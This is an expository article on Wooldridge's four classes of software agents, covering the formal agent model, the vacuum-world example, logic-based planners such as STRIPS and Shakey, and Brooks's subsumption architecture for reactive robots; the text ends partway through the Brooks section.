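# Wooldridge's four classes of software agents and how each decides what to do

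## What an agent is, and the four classes Wooldridge distinguished

In computer science, an agent is a program or machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions to pursue objectives its designers gave it. Autopilots, warehouse robots and mail-filtering programs are all agents. By the late 1990s, researchers were building agents that got from sensing to acting in very different ways. In *Intelligent Agents* (1999), a chapter of a textbook on multi-agent systems, Michael Wooldridge sorted these designs into four classes: agents that work out what to do by logical proof, agents that respond directly to the current situation, agents that keep explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and agents that split the decision among layers of software.

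Wooldridge concedes that researchers agree autonomy matters but have no agreed definition of "agent". He adapts his own definition from *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), an earlier survey of the field. An agent is a computer system that sits in some environment and can act there autonomously to meet its design objectives. "Autonomously" means that the system acts without the intervention of people or other systems, and controls its own internal state and behaviour.

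The usual example of an agent is a thermostat, though Wooldridge himself calls it overused. Its environment is a room, and its sensor delivers one of two signals, "too cold" or "temperature OK". What an agent's sensors deliver at one moment is called a percept. The thermostat turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if the temperature is OK. It has only partial control of its environment, since the room may stay cold with the heating on if someone has left the door open. The same action in apparently the same circumstances can therefore have different effects, and any agent outside a trivial environment has to be ready for its actions to fail. The environment need not be physical. Wooldridge's other example is xbiff, a small Unix program that watches a user's incoming mail and changes an icon on the screen when there are unread messages.

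The definition excludes MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on blood infections. It got its facts from a user at a keyboard and gave its advice back to that user, so it neither sensed nor acted on any environment. The definition also excludes objects in object-oriented programming. Once an object has made a method public, other objects can run that method whenever they like, whereas an agent may decline a request. Wooldridge quotes a slogan for this difference: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." The exact boundary matters little. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their AI textbook, are willing to count a clock as a degenerate agent with no percepts, and regard the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization".

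### What makes an agent intelligent

Few people would call a thermostat intelligent. Wooldridge keeps that word for agents capable of flexible action, and gives flexibility three marks:

- reactivity: the agent perceives its environment and responds in time to changes in it;
- pro-activeness: the agent takes the initiative in pursuing its goals;
- social ability: the agent interacts with other agents, and possibly with people.

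The 1995 survey listed a fourth property, autonomy, which Wooldridge had made part of the definition of an agent by 1999. He uses "social ability" to mean much more than exchanging data. An agent may need help from others that have their own goals, and then it has to negotiate. He sets this aside because his chapter covers the decisions of a single agent in an environment without others.

The remaining two properties, reactivity and pro-activeness, are each easy to build alone but hard to combine. Any ordinary procedure in a programming language is goal-directed. The programmer assumes that certain conditions hold when it starts, and if they do, it runs to the end and delivers its result. This works for a compiler, but it assumes that nothing relevant changes while the procedure runs and that the goal remains worth achieving until it finishes. If either assumption fails, the procedure carries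 on anyway or crashes. A purely reactive system is no harder to build, as the thermostat shows.

It is hard to build an agent that follows a long procedure towards a goal, stops when the procedure can no longer work or the goal no longer matters, and yet does not reconsider so often that it never finishes anything. Wooldridge points out that people are bad at this too. Some managers persist with doomed projects, and others switch between projects without completing any. He judged the problem essentially open in 1999, and much of the history of the four classes consists of attempts to solve it.

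### Five properties of environments

How hard it is for an agent to decide well depends heavily on its environment. Wooldridge adopts Russell and Norvig's list of five distinctions between environments, each with an easier and a harder side.

| Easier | Harder | Why deciding gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible: the sensors give complete, accurate, up-to-date information about the environment | Inaccessible | The agent has to keep its own record of whatever its sensors do not currently show |
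| Deterministic: each action has one guaranteed effect | Non-deterministic | An action can fail, so the agent must check results and have something else to try |
| Episodic: experience falls into separate episodes, and nothing done in one affects the next | Non-episodic | The agent must think ahead, because an action now changes its later options |
| Static: nothing changes except through the agent's own actions | Dynamic | The world moves while the agent is deciding, and a good answer can come too late |
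| Discrete: there is a fixed, finite number of percepts and actions | Continuous | The agent cannot go through the cases one by one and has to lump endless values together |

Chess without a clock is easy on every row but the third. Taxi driving is hard on all five, and Russell and Norvig rate medical diagnosis the same way. Some of these answers depend on the agent as much as on the world. Poker, for example, is deterministic only for a player who can keep track of the order of the cards in the deck. More generally, an environment with hidden parts tends to look non-deterministic even if it is not, because the hidden parts keep producing surprises. Russell and Norvig conclude that, for practical purposes, agents must treat most real situations as non-deterministic.

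### The formal model

Wooldridge's mathematics needs only sets and functions. Let $S$ be the set of states the environment can be in and $A$ the set of actions open to the agent. A standard agent is a function

$$\text{action} : S^* \to A$$

where $S^*$ is the set of finite sequences of states. The agent's input is therefore its entire history, every state it has encountered up to now, and its output is the next action. The environment is a function too:

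$$\text{env} : S \times A \to \wp(S)$$

The environment function takes the current state and the agent's action and gives the set of states that could come next. If that set always has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic.

An agent and its environment together generate histories. A history starts with a state $s_0$, followed by the action $a_0$ that the agent chooses there, one of the possible resulting states $s_1$, the action $a_1$ that the agent chooses given $s_0$ and $s_1$, and so on, usually without end. A property that holds in every possible history is an invariant of that agent in that environment. For example, we would want "the reactor does not blow up" to be an invariant of a nuclear reactor's controller. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same set of possible histories in every environment, regardless of how they work internally.

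A purely reactive agent has a simpler function,

$$\text{action} : S \to A$$

which takes the present state alone. The thermostat is one. Given "too cold" it turns the heating on, whatever the temperature was an hour ago.

So far the agent has received the state of the environment itself, which is more than real sensors provide. Wooldridge therefore adds a function $\text{see} : S \to P$, which maps each state to a percept from a set $P$. Different states can give the same percept. In his example, the world has just two facts, whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister, which gives four possible states. The thermostat has only two percepts, so it cannot distinguish a cold room under Major from a cold room under anybody else. This does the thermostat no harm, but a driver may get the same percept from an empty lane and a lane with a car in the blind spot, which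 is dangerous.

Hence the third kind of agent in the model, one that maintains an internal state. Let $I$ be the set of internal states. A state-based agent has three functions:

$$\text{see} : S \to P \qquad \text{next} : I \times P \to I \qquad \text{action} : I \to A$$

An agent with internal state begins in some initial state $i_0$. On each cycle, *see* produces a percept, *next* combines that percept with the old internal state to produce a new one, and *action* takes the new state and returns what to do. Russell and Norvig's taxi driver shows what the internal state is for. Some older cars had no separate central brake light, so a single camera image did not always show whether such a car was braking. If the driver has stored the previous image, it can detect two red lights coming on together.

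### Which agents can imitate which

Any purely reactive agent has an equivalent standard agent, which applies the same rule to the last state in the sequence and ignores the others. The reverse is not true. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on only at the second "too cold" reading in a row, so that a passing draught does not start the boiler. As a standard agent, it maps the sequence (cold) to "off" and the sequence (cold, cold) to "on". A purely reactive agent must take the same action every time the state is "too cold", so it is wrong at the second reading if that action is "off" and at the first if it is "on". Purely reactive agents fail in the same way whenever the right action in a state depends on how the agent got there.

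State-based and standard agents, however, can reproduce each other's behavior exactly. The proof, which Wooldridge leaves as an exercise, consists of two constructions.

Any state-based agent can be rewritten as a standard agent, which is a function from sequences of states to actions. Given the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_u$, the function computes $i_1 = \text{next}(i_0, \text{see}(s_0))$, then $i_2 = \text{next}(i_1, \text{see}(s_1))$, and so on up to $i_{u+1}$, and returns $\text{action}(i_{u+1})$. Because $i_0$ and the functions $\text{see}$, $\text{next}$ and $\text{action}$ are fixed, the result depends only on the sequence of states.

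Any standard agent can also be converted into an agent with internal state. The internal state is a list of the environment's states so far. The function *see* returns each state unchanged, *next* adds it to the end of the list, and *action* applies the standard agent's function to the list. The two agents then choose the same action at every step.

This direction requires perfect perception. If *see* maps two states to the same percept, the state-based agent can imitate only standard agents that choose actions from sequences of percepts, and Wooldridge redefines the standard agent's function as $P^* \to A$ after introducing *see*. This direction also requires unlimited storage. Russell and Norvig describe a similar program that appends every percept to a stored sequence and looks up the sequence in a table of actions. The program works in principle, but they estimate that the table for chess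 would need about $35^{100}$ entries. A practical state-based agent has to store far less than its whole past, and much of the skill in designing one lies in choosing a summary that is still good enough to act on.

### Three uses of the word "reactive"

Anyone reading this literature runs into "reactive" constantly, and it does not always mean the same thing.

The word "reactive" sometimes describes behaviour. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) calls a system reactive if it responds dynamically to changes in its environment, which excludes a robot that follows a plan without checking that its operations are working. Reactivity as a mark of intelligence has this sense. "Purely reactive" describes a mathematical function that does not take history as an input. "Reactive architecture" refers to a style of design, which Wooldridge and Jennings define as having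 no central symbolic model of the world and no complex symbolic reasoning. Müller, in a survey of agent architectures, notes that these designs were also called "behaviour-based" or "situated", and that they typically use simple situation-action rules and very little information.

A thermostat is reactive in all of these senses, which may be why they are easy to confuse. A chess program that searches millions of continuations from a full description of the current position, and stores nothing between moves, is purely reactive because its move depends only on the present state. Its design, however, is very far from a reactive architecture, and if its clock runs out during the search, its behaviour is not reactive either. A robot made of simple behaviours, one of which uses a timer, has a reactive architecture but is not purely reactive, because the timer carries information over from the past.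 The function $S \to A$ also puts no limit on how long the agent may take to compute it, and slow computation is the main complaint against the oldest of the four classes.

### The four classes

The formal model does not specify how the functions *next* and *action* work. An agent architecture does, by defining the data structures inside the agent, the operations on them and the flow of control between them. Wooldridge's classes are four ways of doing this.

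- Logic-based agents decide what to do by logical deduction.
- Reactive agents use some form of direct mapping from situation to action.
- Belief-desire-intention agents, or BDI agents, decide by manipulating data structures that represent their beliefs, desires and intentions.
- Layered agents decide by means of several layers of software, each of which deals with the environment at a different level of abstraction.

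The four classes are different ways to build the action function. Because state-based and standard agents are equivalent, a programmer could, given unlimited time and storage, make any of the classes that keep an internal state imitate the others. In one of Wooldridge's exercises, students encode the reactive, BDI and layered architectures in first-order logic. In practice, the classes differ in how long a decision takes and in how much work it is to write the agent and predict what it will do.

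### The vacuum world

A small problem that Wooldridge adapts from Russell and Norvig makes the designs easier to compare. A cleaning robot works in a room divided into a three-by-three grid of squares. The first coordinate increases eastward and the second northward, so (0,0) is the south-west corner and (2,2) the north-east. The robot starts at (0,0), facing north, and never leaves the room. It has two percepts: *dirt*, if there is dirt on the square beneath it, and *null*, if there is none. It has three actions: go forward one square, turn right by 90 degrees, and suck up dirt. It must continually move around the room, looking for dirt and removing it.

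Wooldridge fixes the route in advance. The robot goes north up the first column to (0,2), east to (1,2), south down the middle column to (1,0), east to (2,0), north to (2,2), and then home to (0,0). The robot cannot turn left, so it makes three right turns whenever the route bends left.

This environment is inaccessible because the sensor doesn't detect the robot's position, its heading, or the condition of the other eight squares. A robot that chose its actions from its current percept alone would clean at most three of the nine squares. It should suck when it perceives *dirt*, which leaves only the action for *null* to choose. If that action is "turn", the robot spins on its starting square for ever. If it is "forward", the robot cleans the first column and then stops at the north wall.

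So the robot needs an internal state, which would naturally hold its position and heading. It can keep these up to date without sensing them. If it was at (0,0) facing north and its last action was "forward", it is now at (0,1). The last action is not an input to the function *next*, but the old internal state determines it.

Even position and heading are not enough for the robot to follow Wooldridge's route and return to (0,0). On the way out, the robot arrives at (1,0) facing south and has to leave facing east, which means turning right through west and north. Its rule for "at (1,0), facing west" must therefore be "turn". On the way home, it can enter (0,0) only from (1,0) heading west, which that rule prevents, or from (0,1) heading south. But the outward journey requires "forward" at (0,1) facing north and at (0,2) facing east, so the robot moves on before it can turn south on either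 square, and it starts the outward route again. Wooldridge remarks that the rules for the return leg are easy to write, which is true if the robot also stores whether it is going out or coming home.

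## Choosing actions by logical proof, from 1959

Logic-based agents are the oldest of the four classes. The designer states in formal logic what the world is like and what the agent should do, and a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) works out the next action. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) proposed the first such program, the advice taker. He had presented the paper at a conference in November 1958, and many bibliographies date it to 1959.

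McCarthy noticed that programmers instruct computers with commands, while people mostly instruct each other with statements of fact and a few words about what they want. Anyone who changes a list of commands has to know how the existing program works, but someone adding a fact does not, so he hoped that people could improve the advice taker just by telling it things.

His example is a man who is at his desk and wants to be at the airport. The program has facts about location: the man is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the county. It also has the facts that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and some general rules about going from place to place. It deduces that the man can walk to the car, that he would then be at the car, that he could then drive to the airport, and that walking and then driving would therefore get him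 there. A last rule turns this into behaviour. If a sequence of actions leads to something the man wants, the program may conclude "do" followed by the first action in the sequence. Here it concludes

$$\text{do}(\text{go}(\text{desk}, \text{car}, \text{walking}))$$

and whenever it deduces a sentence of this form, it carries out the action.

In the discussion printed with the paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel suggested that it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He complained that the example ignored the possibility that a taxi might be cheaper and left out the time of the flight, and McCarthy replied that he had simplified on purpose. Bar-Hillel's better objection was that a machine with a human's knowledge would have millions of facts in memory, and nobody had explained how it would pick out the few it needed. McCarthy had only a sketch of an answer, in which the program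 would look up facts filed under its goal and then under more and more general versions of that goal. He expected that adding complexity would be easy once researchers had solved the conceptual problems at this small scale, but the experiments of the next decade did little to support this.

### Plans from proofs, and the frame problem

In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) showed how his theorem prover, QA3, could produce whole plans. He treated an action as a function from one state of the world to the next. If $s$ is a state, then $\text{push}(B, b, c, s)$ is the state that results from pushing box $B$ from place $b$ to place $c$.

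Suppose the box is at $b$ in the starting state $s_1$, and that two axioms cover pushing it from $b$ to $c$ and from $c$ to $d$. The prover has to show that there is some state in which the box is at $d$. It does this by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction, and on the way it records what the state would have to be:

1. Assume that the box is at $d$ in no state at all.
2. Then it is at $c$ in no state either, because a push from $c$ would take it to $d$. The answer so far is $\text{push}(B, c, d, s)$, with $s$ still unknown.
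3. Then it is at $b$ in no state either, by the other axiom. The answer becomes $\text{push}(B, c, d, \text{push}(B, b, c, s))$.
4. But the box is at $b$ in $s_1$. This is the contradiction, and it fixes $s$ as $s_1$.

Read from the inside outwards, the answer is a plan: push the box from $b$ to $c$, then from $c$ to $d$.

The method worked on small puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With thirteen axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc version, which takes seven moves. It generated 98 intermediate formulas and kept 25, 12 of which were irrelevant to the proof. But several people had written axioms for the puzzle, and many of their versions produced no solution. Green warned that the four-disc version could be much harder.

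The worst difficulty was the frame problem. Suppose a robot is at $a$, box $B$ is at $b$ and box $C$ is at $c$. The robot goes to $b$ and pushes $B$ back to $a$. Any person would know that $C$ is still at $c$, but the prover cannot derive this, because its fact about $C$ applies only to the starting state and the axiom for pushing $B$ covers only $B$. Somebody has to add an axiom that pushing one object leaves the others where they were, and similar axioms for every other combination of an action and a kind of fact that the action does not affect.

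These axioms are tedious to write and even more laborious to use, because the prover has to apply them again in each new state. If a robot makes ten pushes among twenty boxes, the prover needs 190 inferences of the form "this box has not moved" to work out where everything ends up. In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, Raphael (1970) listed the need to re-establish every unchanged and irrelevant property after each change of state as a main disadvantage of Green's approach. Green also saw that the axiom behind these inferences is not always true, because a box that the robot is pushing may knock into another one.

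### Shakey and STRIPS

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at SRI worked on a real robot called Shakey, a wheeled cart the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. It got its name because the camera shook when it moved. It had no arms, so it could change its surroundings only by pushing large boxes from one room to another. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) conceded that people commonly think such tasks need little intelligence, but argued that they raise important conceptual problems.

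The planner that came out of this work, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), avoids most of the frame problem by using logic for less. As Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe it, the program keeps a list of formulas describing one state of the world, and uses the theorem prover only for questions about that state. A separate search procedure handles the changes from state to state. Each action has a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For pushing object $k$ from $m$ to $n$, these are:

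- precondition: the robot is at $m$ and $k$ is at $m$;
- delete: the robot is at $m$; $k$ is at $m$;
- add: the robot is at $n$; $k$ is at $n$.

When the robot pushes $B$ from $b$ to $a$, STRIPS changes those facts and leaves the rest of the list alone, so $C$ is still listed as being at $c$. The convention that an action changes only the facts in its two lists became known as the STRIPS assumption.

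The theorem prover also helps choose the actions. Suppose the goal is for $B$ to be at $a$. STRIPS tries and fails to prove that it already is. The unfinished proof shows which fact is missing, so the program looks for an action that adds it and finds the push from $b$ to $a$. That action requires the robot to be at $b$. STRIPS can't prove this either, because the robot is at $a$, but it finds that going from $a$ to $b$ would add the missing fact. The robot can do that at once, so the complete plan is to go to $b$ and then push $B$ to $a$.

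The convention needs care with facts that follow from other facts. If the list also contains "$B$ is next to $C$", pushing $B$ away makes this false, although the description of the push does not mention it. STRIPS therefore recorded, for each derived fact, the basic facts it depended on. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem vague and flawed, and noted that many years had passed before anyone gave it a satisfactory formal meaning. They also said the planner assumed that only one action happens at a time, actions are instantaneous, and nothing changes except through the planned actions.

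Shakey could not rely on these assumptions, because its actions often had results that the planner had not predicted. A monitoring program checked the world after each step. It had already worked out which facts the remaining steps needed at each point in the plan. It first checked whether the goal already held, then searched backwards through the plan for a point whose required facts were all true. The robot continued from that point, which might mean skipping a step that an unexpected result had made unnecessary or repeating one that had failed. If the monitor found no such point, the robot made a new plan. The monitor assumed its sensor readings were correct.

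### Wooldridge's procedure

In STRIPS, logic answers questions and a search procedure picks the actions. The logic-based agent that Wooldridge presents in 1999 is closer to McCarthy's idea, because the proof itself picks the action. The agent's internal state is a database $\Delta$ of logical formulas, such as $\text{Open}(\text{valve221})$. These play the part of beliefs and may be wrong. The agent also has a set $\rho$ of deduction rules, written by the programmer so that whenever $\text{Do}(a)$ is provable, $a$ is the best action. On each cycle the agent updates the database and runs this procedure:

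1. Take the possible actions one at a time. For each action $a$, try to prove $\text{Do}(a)$ from $\Delta$ using $\rho$. At the first success, return $a$ and stop.
2. If no proof succeeds, go through the actions again. Return the first $a$ for which $\neg\text{Do}(a)$ ("do not do $a$") is not provable.
3. If $\neg\text{Do}(a)$ is provable for every action, return *null*, meaning no action.

The agent takes an action that its rules prescribe. If there is none, it takes one that the rules do not forbid, and otherwise it does nothing. If the rules prescribe two actions, it takes the one that comes first in its list of actions.

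For the vacuum robot, the database holds at most three kinds of fact: the robot's square, its heading, and any dirt beneath it. Wooldridge writes out five rules and leaves the others to the reader:

- (1.1) $\text{In}(x,y) \wedge \text{Dirt}(x,y) \rightarrow \text{Do}(\textit{suck})$
- (1.2) $\text{In}(0,0) \wedge \text{Facing}(\textit{north}) \wedge \neg\text{Dirt}(0,0) \rightarrow \text{Do}(\textit{forward})$
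- (1.3) $\text{In}(0,1) \wedge \text{Facing}(\textit{north}) \wedge \neg\text{Dirt}(0,1) \rightarrow \text{Do}(\textit{forward})$
- (1.4) $\text{In}(0,2) \wedge \text{Facing}(\textit{north}) \wedge \neg\text{Dirt}(0,2) \rightarrow \text{Do}(\textit{turn})$
- (1.5) $\text{In}(0,2) \wedge \text{Facing}(\textit{east}) \rightarrow \text{Do}(\textit{forward})$

After each action, the function *next* replaces all the old facts about position, heading and dirt with new ones. The table below shows the start of a run with dirt on squares (0,2) and (1,2). Each row shows the database after the action in the row above.

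| Cycle | Percept | Database | Rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | null | In(0,0), Facing(north) | 1.2 | forward |
| 2 | null | In(0,1), Facing(north) | 1.3 | forward |
| 3 | dirt | In(0,2), Facing(north), Dirt(0,2) | 1.1 | suck |
| 4 | null | In(0,2), Facing(north) | 1.4 | turn |
| 5 | null | In(0,2), Facing(east) | 1.5 | forward |
| 6 | dirt | In(1,2), Facing(east), Dirt(1,2) | 1.1 | suck |
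| 7 | null | In(1,2), Facing(east) | none | see below |

Payne's lecture slides *Deductive Reasoning Agents* (2013) give a similar run in which the database records both patches of dirt from the start. Wooldridge's robot could not have both facts that early, because it senses only the square it is on.

In cycle 1 of the example, the database contains nothing about dirt, and in classical logic that absence does not imply $\neg\text{Dirt}(0,0)$. Rule 1.2 can fire only if *next* adds the negative fact or the prover treats whatever is missing from the database as false, as the programming language Prolog does.

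In cycle 7 none of the five rules applies, so the robot looks for an action that its rules do not forbid. Because the rules never forbid anything, it takes the first action in its list. Wooldridge lists the actions as forward, suck, turn, so a robot with only these five rules would move forward to (2,2) and then drive at the east wall for ever. The missing rule, "turn" at (1,2) when facing east, sends it south instead.

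Rule 1.5 is the only one of the four movement rules that does not check for dirt. This is usually harmless, because the robot cannot have turned east on (0,2) without first cleaning that square. But if dirt falls there just after the turn, rule 1.1 gives $\text{Do}(\textit{suck})$ and rule 1.5 gives $\text{Do}(\textit{forward})$. Wooldridge wants cleaning to take top priority, but his procedure sets priorities only by the order of its list of actions. If "forward" comes first, the robot drives off, *next* deletes the fact about the dirt, and the dirt stays until the robot returns on its next lap. Adding $\neg\text{Dirt}(0,2)$ to the rule fixes this, as does putting "suck" first in the list, which would make the checks in the other rules unnecessary.

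The rules are also clumsy because each one names a specific square. A ten-by-ten room needs at least a hundred rules for a route that an ordinary program could describe in a few nested loops. Wooldridge admits that logic is a cumbersome way to express knowledge of what to do.

### What proof costs

In the vacuum world each proof takes a single step, matching a rule against two or three facts. Proofs take more computation when the designer uses the full power of logic, which is the main reason for choosing logic.

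Wooldridge's databases use first-order logic, which allows general statements about all objects of some kind. There are methods that will eventually find a proof of anything that follows from a first-order database. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can always recognise when there is no proof to find, so a search may never end. If the agent starts by trying to prove $\text{Do}(\textit{forward})$ and no proof exists, it may never try $\text{Do}(\textit{suck})$. To settle for an action that its rules do not forbid, it must also establish that $\neg\text{Do}(a)$ has no proof, which no general method can always do. In practice the designer has to set a time limit and have the agent assume that no proof exists if it hasn't found one by then.

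In propositional logic, which has no variables and treats "valve 221 is open" as a single unit, a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows by checking every combination of true and false for the facts involved. Thirty facts have over a billion combinations. Modern provers usually skip most of them, but the problem is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to verify, while every known method for showing that none exists takes exponential time on some inputs.

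Planning several actions ahead is harder still. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1987), David Chapman showed that any computer program can be encoded as a planning problem in a tidied-up version of the STRIPS notation, so no general method can decide whether a plan exists. His proof uses an infinite initial description of the world. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander removed the variables, which makes the problem finite, and found that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has no more than two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as co-NP-complete ones and probably harder. These are worst-case results, and many practical planning problems have structure that makes them much easier, but a designer who needs a guaranteed response time has to allow for the worst case.

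### Calculative rationality

A slow proof can also lead an agent to take the wrong action. Wooldridge says an agent has calculative rationality if the action it chooses was optimal when it began to decide. If an agent controls a valve that feeds a tank and each of its proofs takes 40 seconds, the action it chooses may no longer be right by the time the proof ends.

- At 12:00:00 the agent senses normal pressure and starts its proof.
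- At 12:00:15 the pressure rises above the safe limit.
- At 12:00:40 the agent proves that it should leave the valve open, and does so. It then senses the high pressure and starts another proof.
- At 12:01:20 it proves that it should close the valve, and closes it.

Each decision was correct when the agent began making it, but the valve stayed open for 65 seconds after it should have closed. The delay can be almost twice the length of a proof if the change comes just after the agent has looked. Whether this matters depends on how fast the world changes. A 40-second delay is acceptable for an agent that schedules next month's deliveries, but not for a driver. Wooldridge considers calculative rationality unacceptable wherever the environment changes faster than the agent can decide.

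All of this assumes that the database is correct. A camera produces an array of numbers, which the agent has to turn into formulas such as $\text{Dirt}(0,1)$. *Deductive Reasoning Agents*, the set of slides for Wooldridge's textbook that Payne's slides are based on, calls this the transduction problem, which is to produce an accurate and adequate symbolic description in time for it to be useful. Shakey's designers made the problem manageable by giving the robot a world of large boxes, walls and doorways. Even in that world, Green doubted that the robot could predict where a box would end up, because the floor was uneven, the box could slip against the bumper, and nobody knew how its weight was distributed. He recommended that the robot push the box, back up, look, and plan again.

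### Weaker logics and reasoning in advance

One remedy is to weaken the logic. If every rule has the form "if these facts hold, then this one holds", a prover can derive all the consequences of a propositional database in time proportional to its size. But rules of this form can't express some things, such as "there is dirt on (0,2) or on (1,2), but I don't know which". Another remedy is to keep the symbols but manipulate them without logic. This can perform well, but Wooldridge thinks it loses arguably the main advantage of the logical approach, that its formulas have a simple and exact meaning.

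Another remedy is to do the reasoning before the agent runs. The designer specifies the agent in logic, and a compiler turns the specification into a form that runs quickly. Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein did this in their work on situated automata. The agent proves nothing while it runs, but its designer can still use logic to explain why it does the right thing.

### Languages for logical agents

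Other researchers kept the logic at run time and designed programming languages around it. In Michael Fisher's Concurrent MetateM, the programmer writes rules in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "since". The left side of each rule is about the past and present, and the right side is about the present and future. On every step, the agent checks the left sides against a record of what has happened. When one matches, the right side of that rule becomes a commitment the agent has to fulfil.

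Wooldridge's example is an agent that controls a resource which only one other agent can hold at a time. It has three rules:

- If $x$ has just asked for the resource, eventually give it to $x$.
- Do not give it to $x$ if $x$ has not asked since last receiving it.
- If you give it to $x$ and to $y$ at the same moment, then $x$ and $y$ are the same agent.

Suppose agents $P$ and $Q$ both ask at moment 1. At moment 2 the controller has two commitments, and the last rule prevents it from fulfilling both at once, so it gives the resource to $P$. At moment 3 it gives the resource to $Q$, because it cannot give it to $P$ again without a second request. The agents are served in turn even though the programmer never wrote a queue. In the slides' version of this example, Snow White hands out sweets to dwarfs. One dwarf asks at every moment, but the others still get their sweets because every request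 creates its own commitment.

Fisher's method comes with a proof that the agent will satisfy its rules if they can be satisfied. But a rule that requires something to happen "eventually" sets no deadline, so a controller could take an hour to hand over the resource and still obey its program.

ConGolog, a language by Yves Lespérance and colleagues, builds on the same kind of notation as Green's plans, in which each action leads from one situation to the next. The programmer writes a program with some choices left open ("pick a box and take it to room 2"), plus axioms for what each action requires and changes. The interpreter uses the axioms to find choices that make the whole program executable, which takes much less search than planning from scratch. Languages of this family handle the frame problem with Raymond Reiter's method. Instead of an axiom for each action and each fact it leaves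 alone, they use one axiom for each kind of fact. For instance, a box is at a place after an action if and only if the action put it there, or it was already there and the action did not move it away.

Yoav Shoham's AGENT0, from about 1990, has a looser connection to logic. Shoham wanted to program agents directly in terms of beliefs and commitments, which others were then formalising in logics of belief, desire and intention. An AGENT0 program lists what the agent can do, its initial beliefs and commitments, and its rules for making new commitments. Under one such rule, the agent agrees to a request to do something at a certain time if it believes that the sender is a friend, that the agent itself can do it, and that it has no other commitment for that time. On each cycle, the agent reads its messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and carries out the commitments that are due. The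 agents could not plan, so in 1993 Becky Thomas designed a successor, PLACA, whose agents could. Wooldridge regards AGENT0 as a prototype, and points out that its interpreter, unlike Concurrent MetateM's, does not really execute the logic that inspired it.

### Theorem proving in 2025 and 2026

Machine theorem proving has improved enormously since these languages appeared. By 2026, AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades, often in a form that a proof-checking program could verify. A logic-based agent can now use many proofs that QA3 could never have found. Better provers help most with reasoning done in advance, when a designer can take a day to prove that a set of rules never opens the wrong valve. Neural networks now routinely name the objects in a picture, which makes part of the transduction problem much easier. But the worst-case results still hold, and a search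 that takes minutes is still too slow for a driver. Wooldridge's agent also has to show that no proof exists before it settles for an action that its rules do not forbid, and a prover that is very good at finding proofs is of limited use for that. A better prover doesn't correct the database either, so an agent that wrongly believes it is at (0,1) can still validly prove that it should go forward.

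## Mapping situations directly to actions, 1985 to 1991

Wooldridge's second class, reactive agents, came out of robotics laboratories where researchers had grown frustrated with planning. In the mid-1980s most mobile robots still worked as Shakey had, with one program to build a model of the world, another to search for a plan, and a third to carry it out. Gat calls this design "sense-plan-act" in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a 1998 history of robot control. These robots were slow, and if one step had an unexpected result, a robot might carry out the rest of its plan in the wrong place. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button.

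Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed the best-known alternative. In *A Mobile Robot Project* (1985), he compared the control programs of the time to diamonds, which a single flaw ruins, and animal brains to balls of mud. Evolution keeps adding lumps to the ball, and if one lump fails, the rest is still a perfectly good ball of mud. Brooks wanted to build robots the same way.

### Brooks's robot

The sense-plan-act design splits a robot's control system into stages, and the robot can do nothing until every stage works. Brooks split it by what the robot should be able to do. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, listed eight levels of competence:

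- 0: avoid contact with objects, whether they move or not;
- 1: wander around without hitting things;
- 2: explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable;
- 3: build a map and plan routes;
- 4: notice changes in the "static" environment;
- 5: reason about identifiable objects and perform tasks with them;
- 6: make and carry out plans that change the world;
- 7: reason about how objects behave, and modify plans accordingly.

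In Brooks's subsumption architecture, the engineer first builds a complete control system for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it. A second layer of control on top brings the robot up to level 1, and so on. Brooks chose the name because higher layers can take over the roles of lower ones. In 1985 he guessed that a housecat performs at about the level of noticing changes.

Each layer is a network of small modules. A module is a finite state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. It can also store data in variables and wait for a set time. Modules send messages along "wires". An input holds only the latest message, so any earlier message the module has not read is lost, which happened quite often. The modules have no shared memory, and no central program controls them.

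A higher layer can interfere with a lower one for a fixed time. It can *suppress* a module's input, replacing the usual messages with its own, or *inhibit* a module's output, blocking the messages. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the interference expires and the lower layer is in control again.

The robot was a cylinder about 17 inches across, with a ring of twelve sonar range sensors and two cameras. A separate machine, connected by radio, did most of the computing. Level 0 had six modules. *Sonar* turned the readings into a map of the obstacles around the robot. *Feelforce* treated each obstacle as pushing the robot away, more strongly the closer it was, and added up the pushes. If the total was large enough, *Runaway* sent a command to *Turn*, which rotated the robot and passed the command on to *Forward*. Meanwhile, *Collide* sent a halt signal to *Forward* whenever something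 was directly ahead.

Level 1 added two modules. *Wander* generated a new heading about every ten seconds. *Avoid* treated that heading as a pull, added it to the pushes from *Feelforce*, and sent the resulting direction to *Turn*. This suppressed the commands from *Runaway*.

Level 2 was supposed to find corridors of free space with the cameras, but that module was unfinished, so Brooks used one based on sonar. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, *Whenlook* inhibited the wandering and started a search for a corridor. *Pathplan* then sent the *Avoid* module headings towards the far end of the corridor, suppressing those from *Wander*. Meanwhile, *Integrate* added up the robot's movements to estimate how far it had got.

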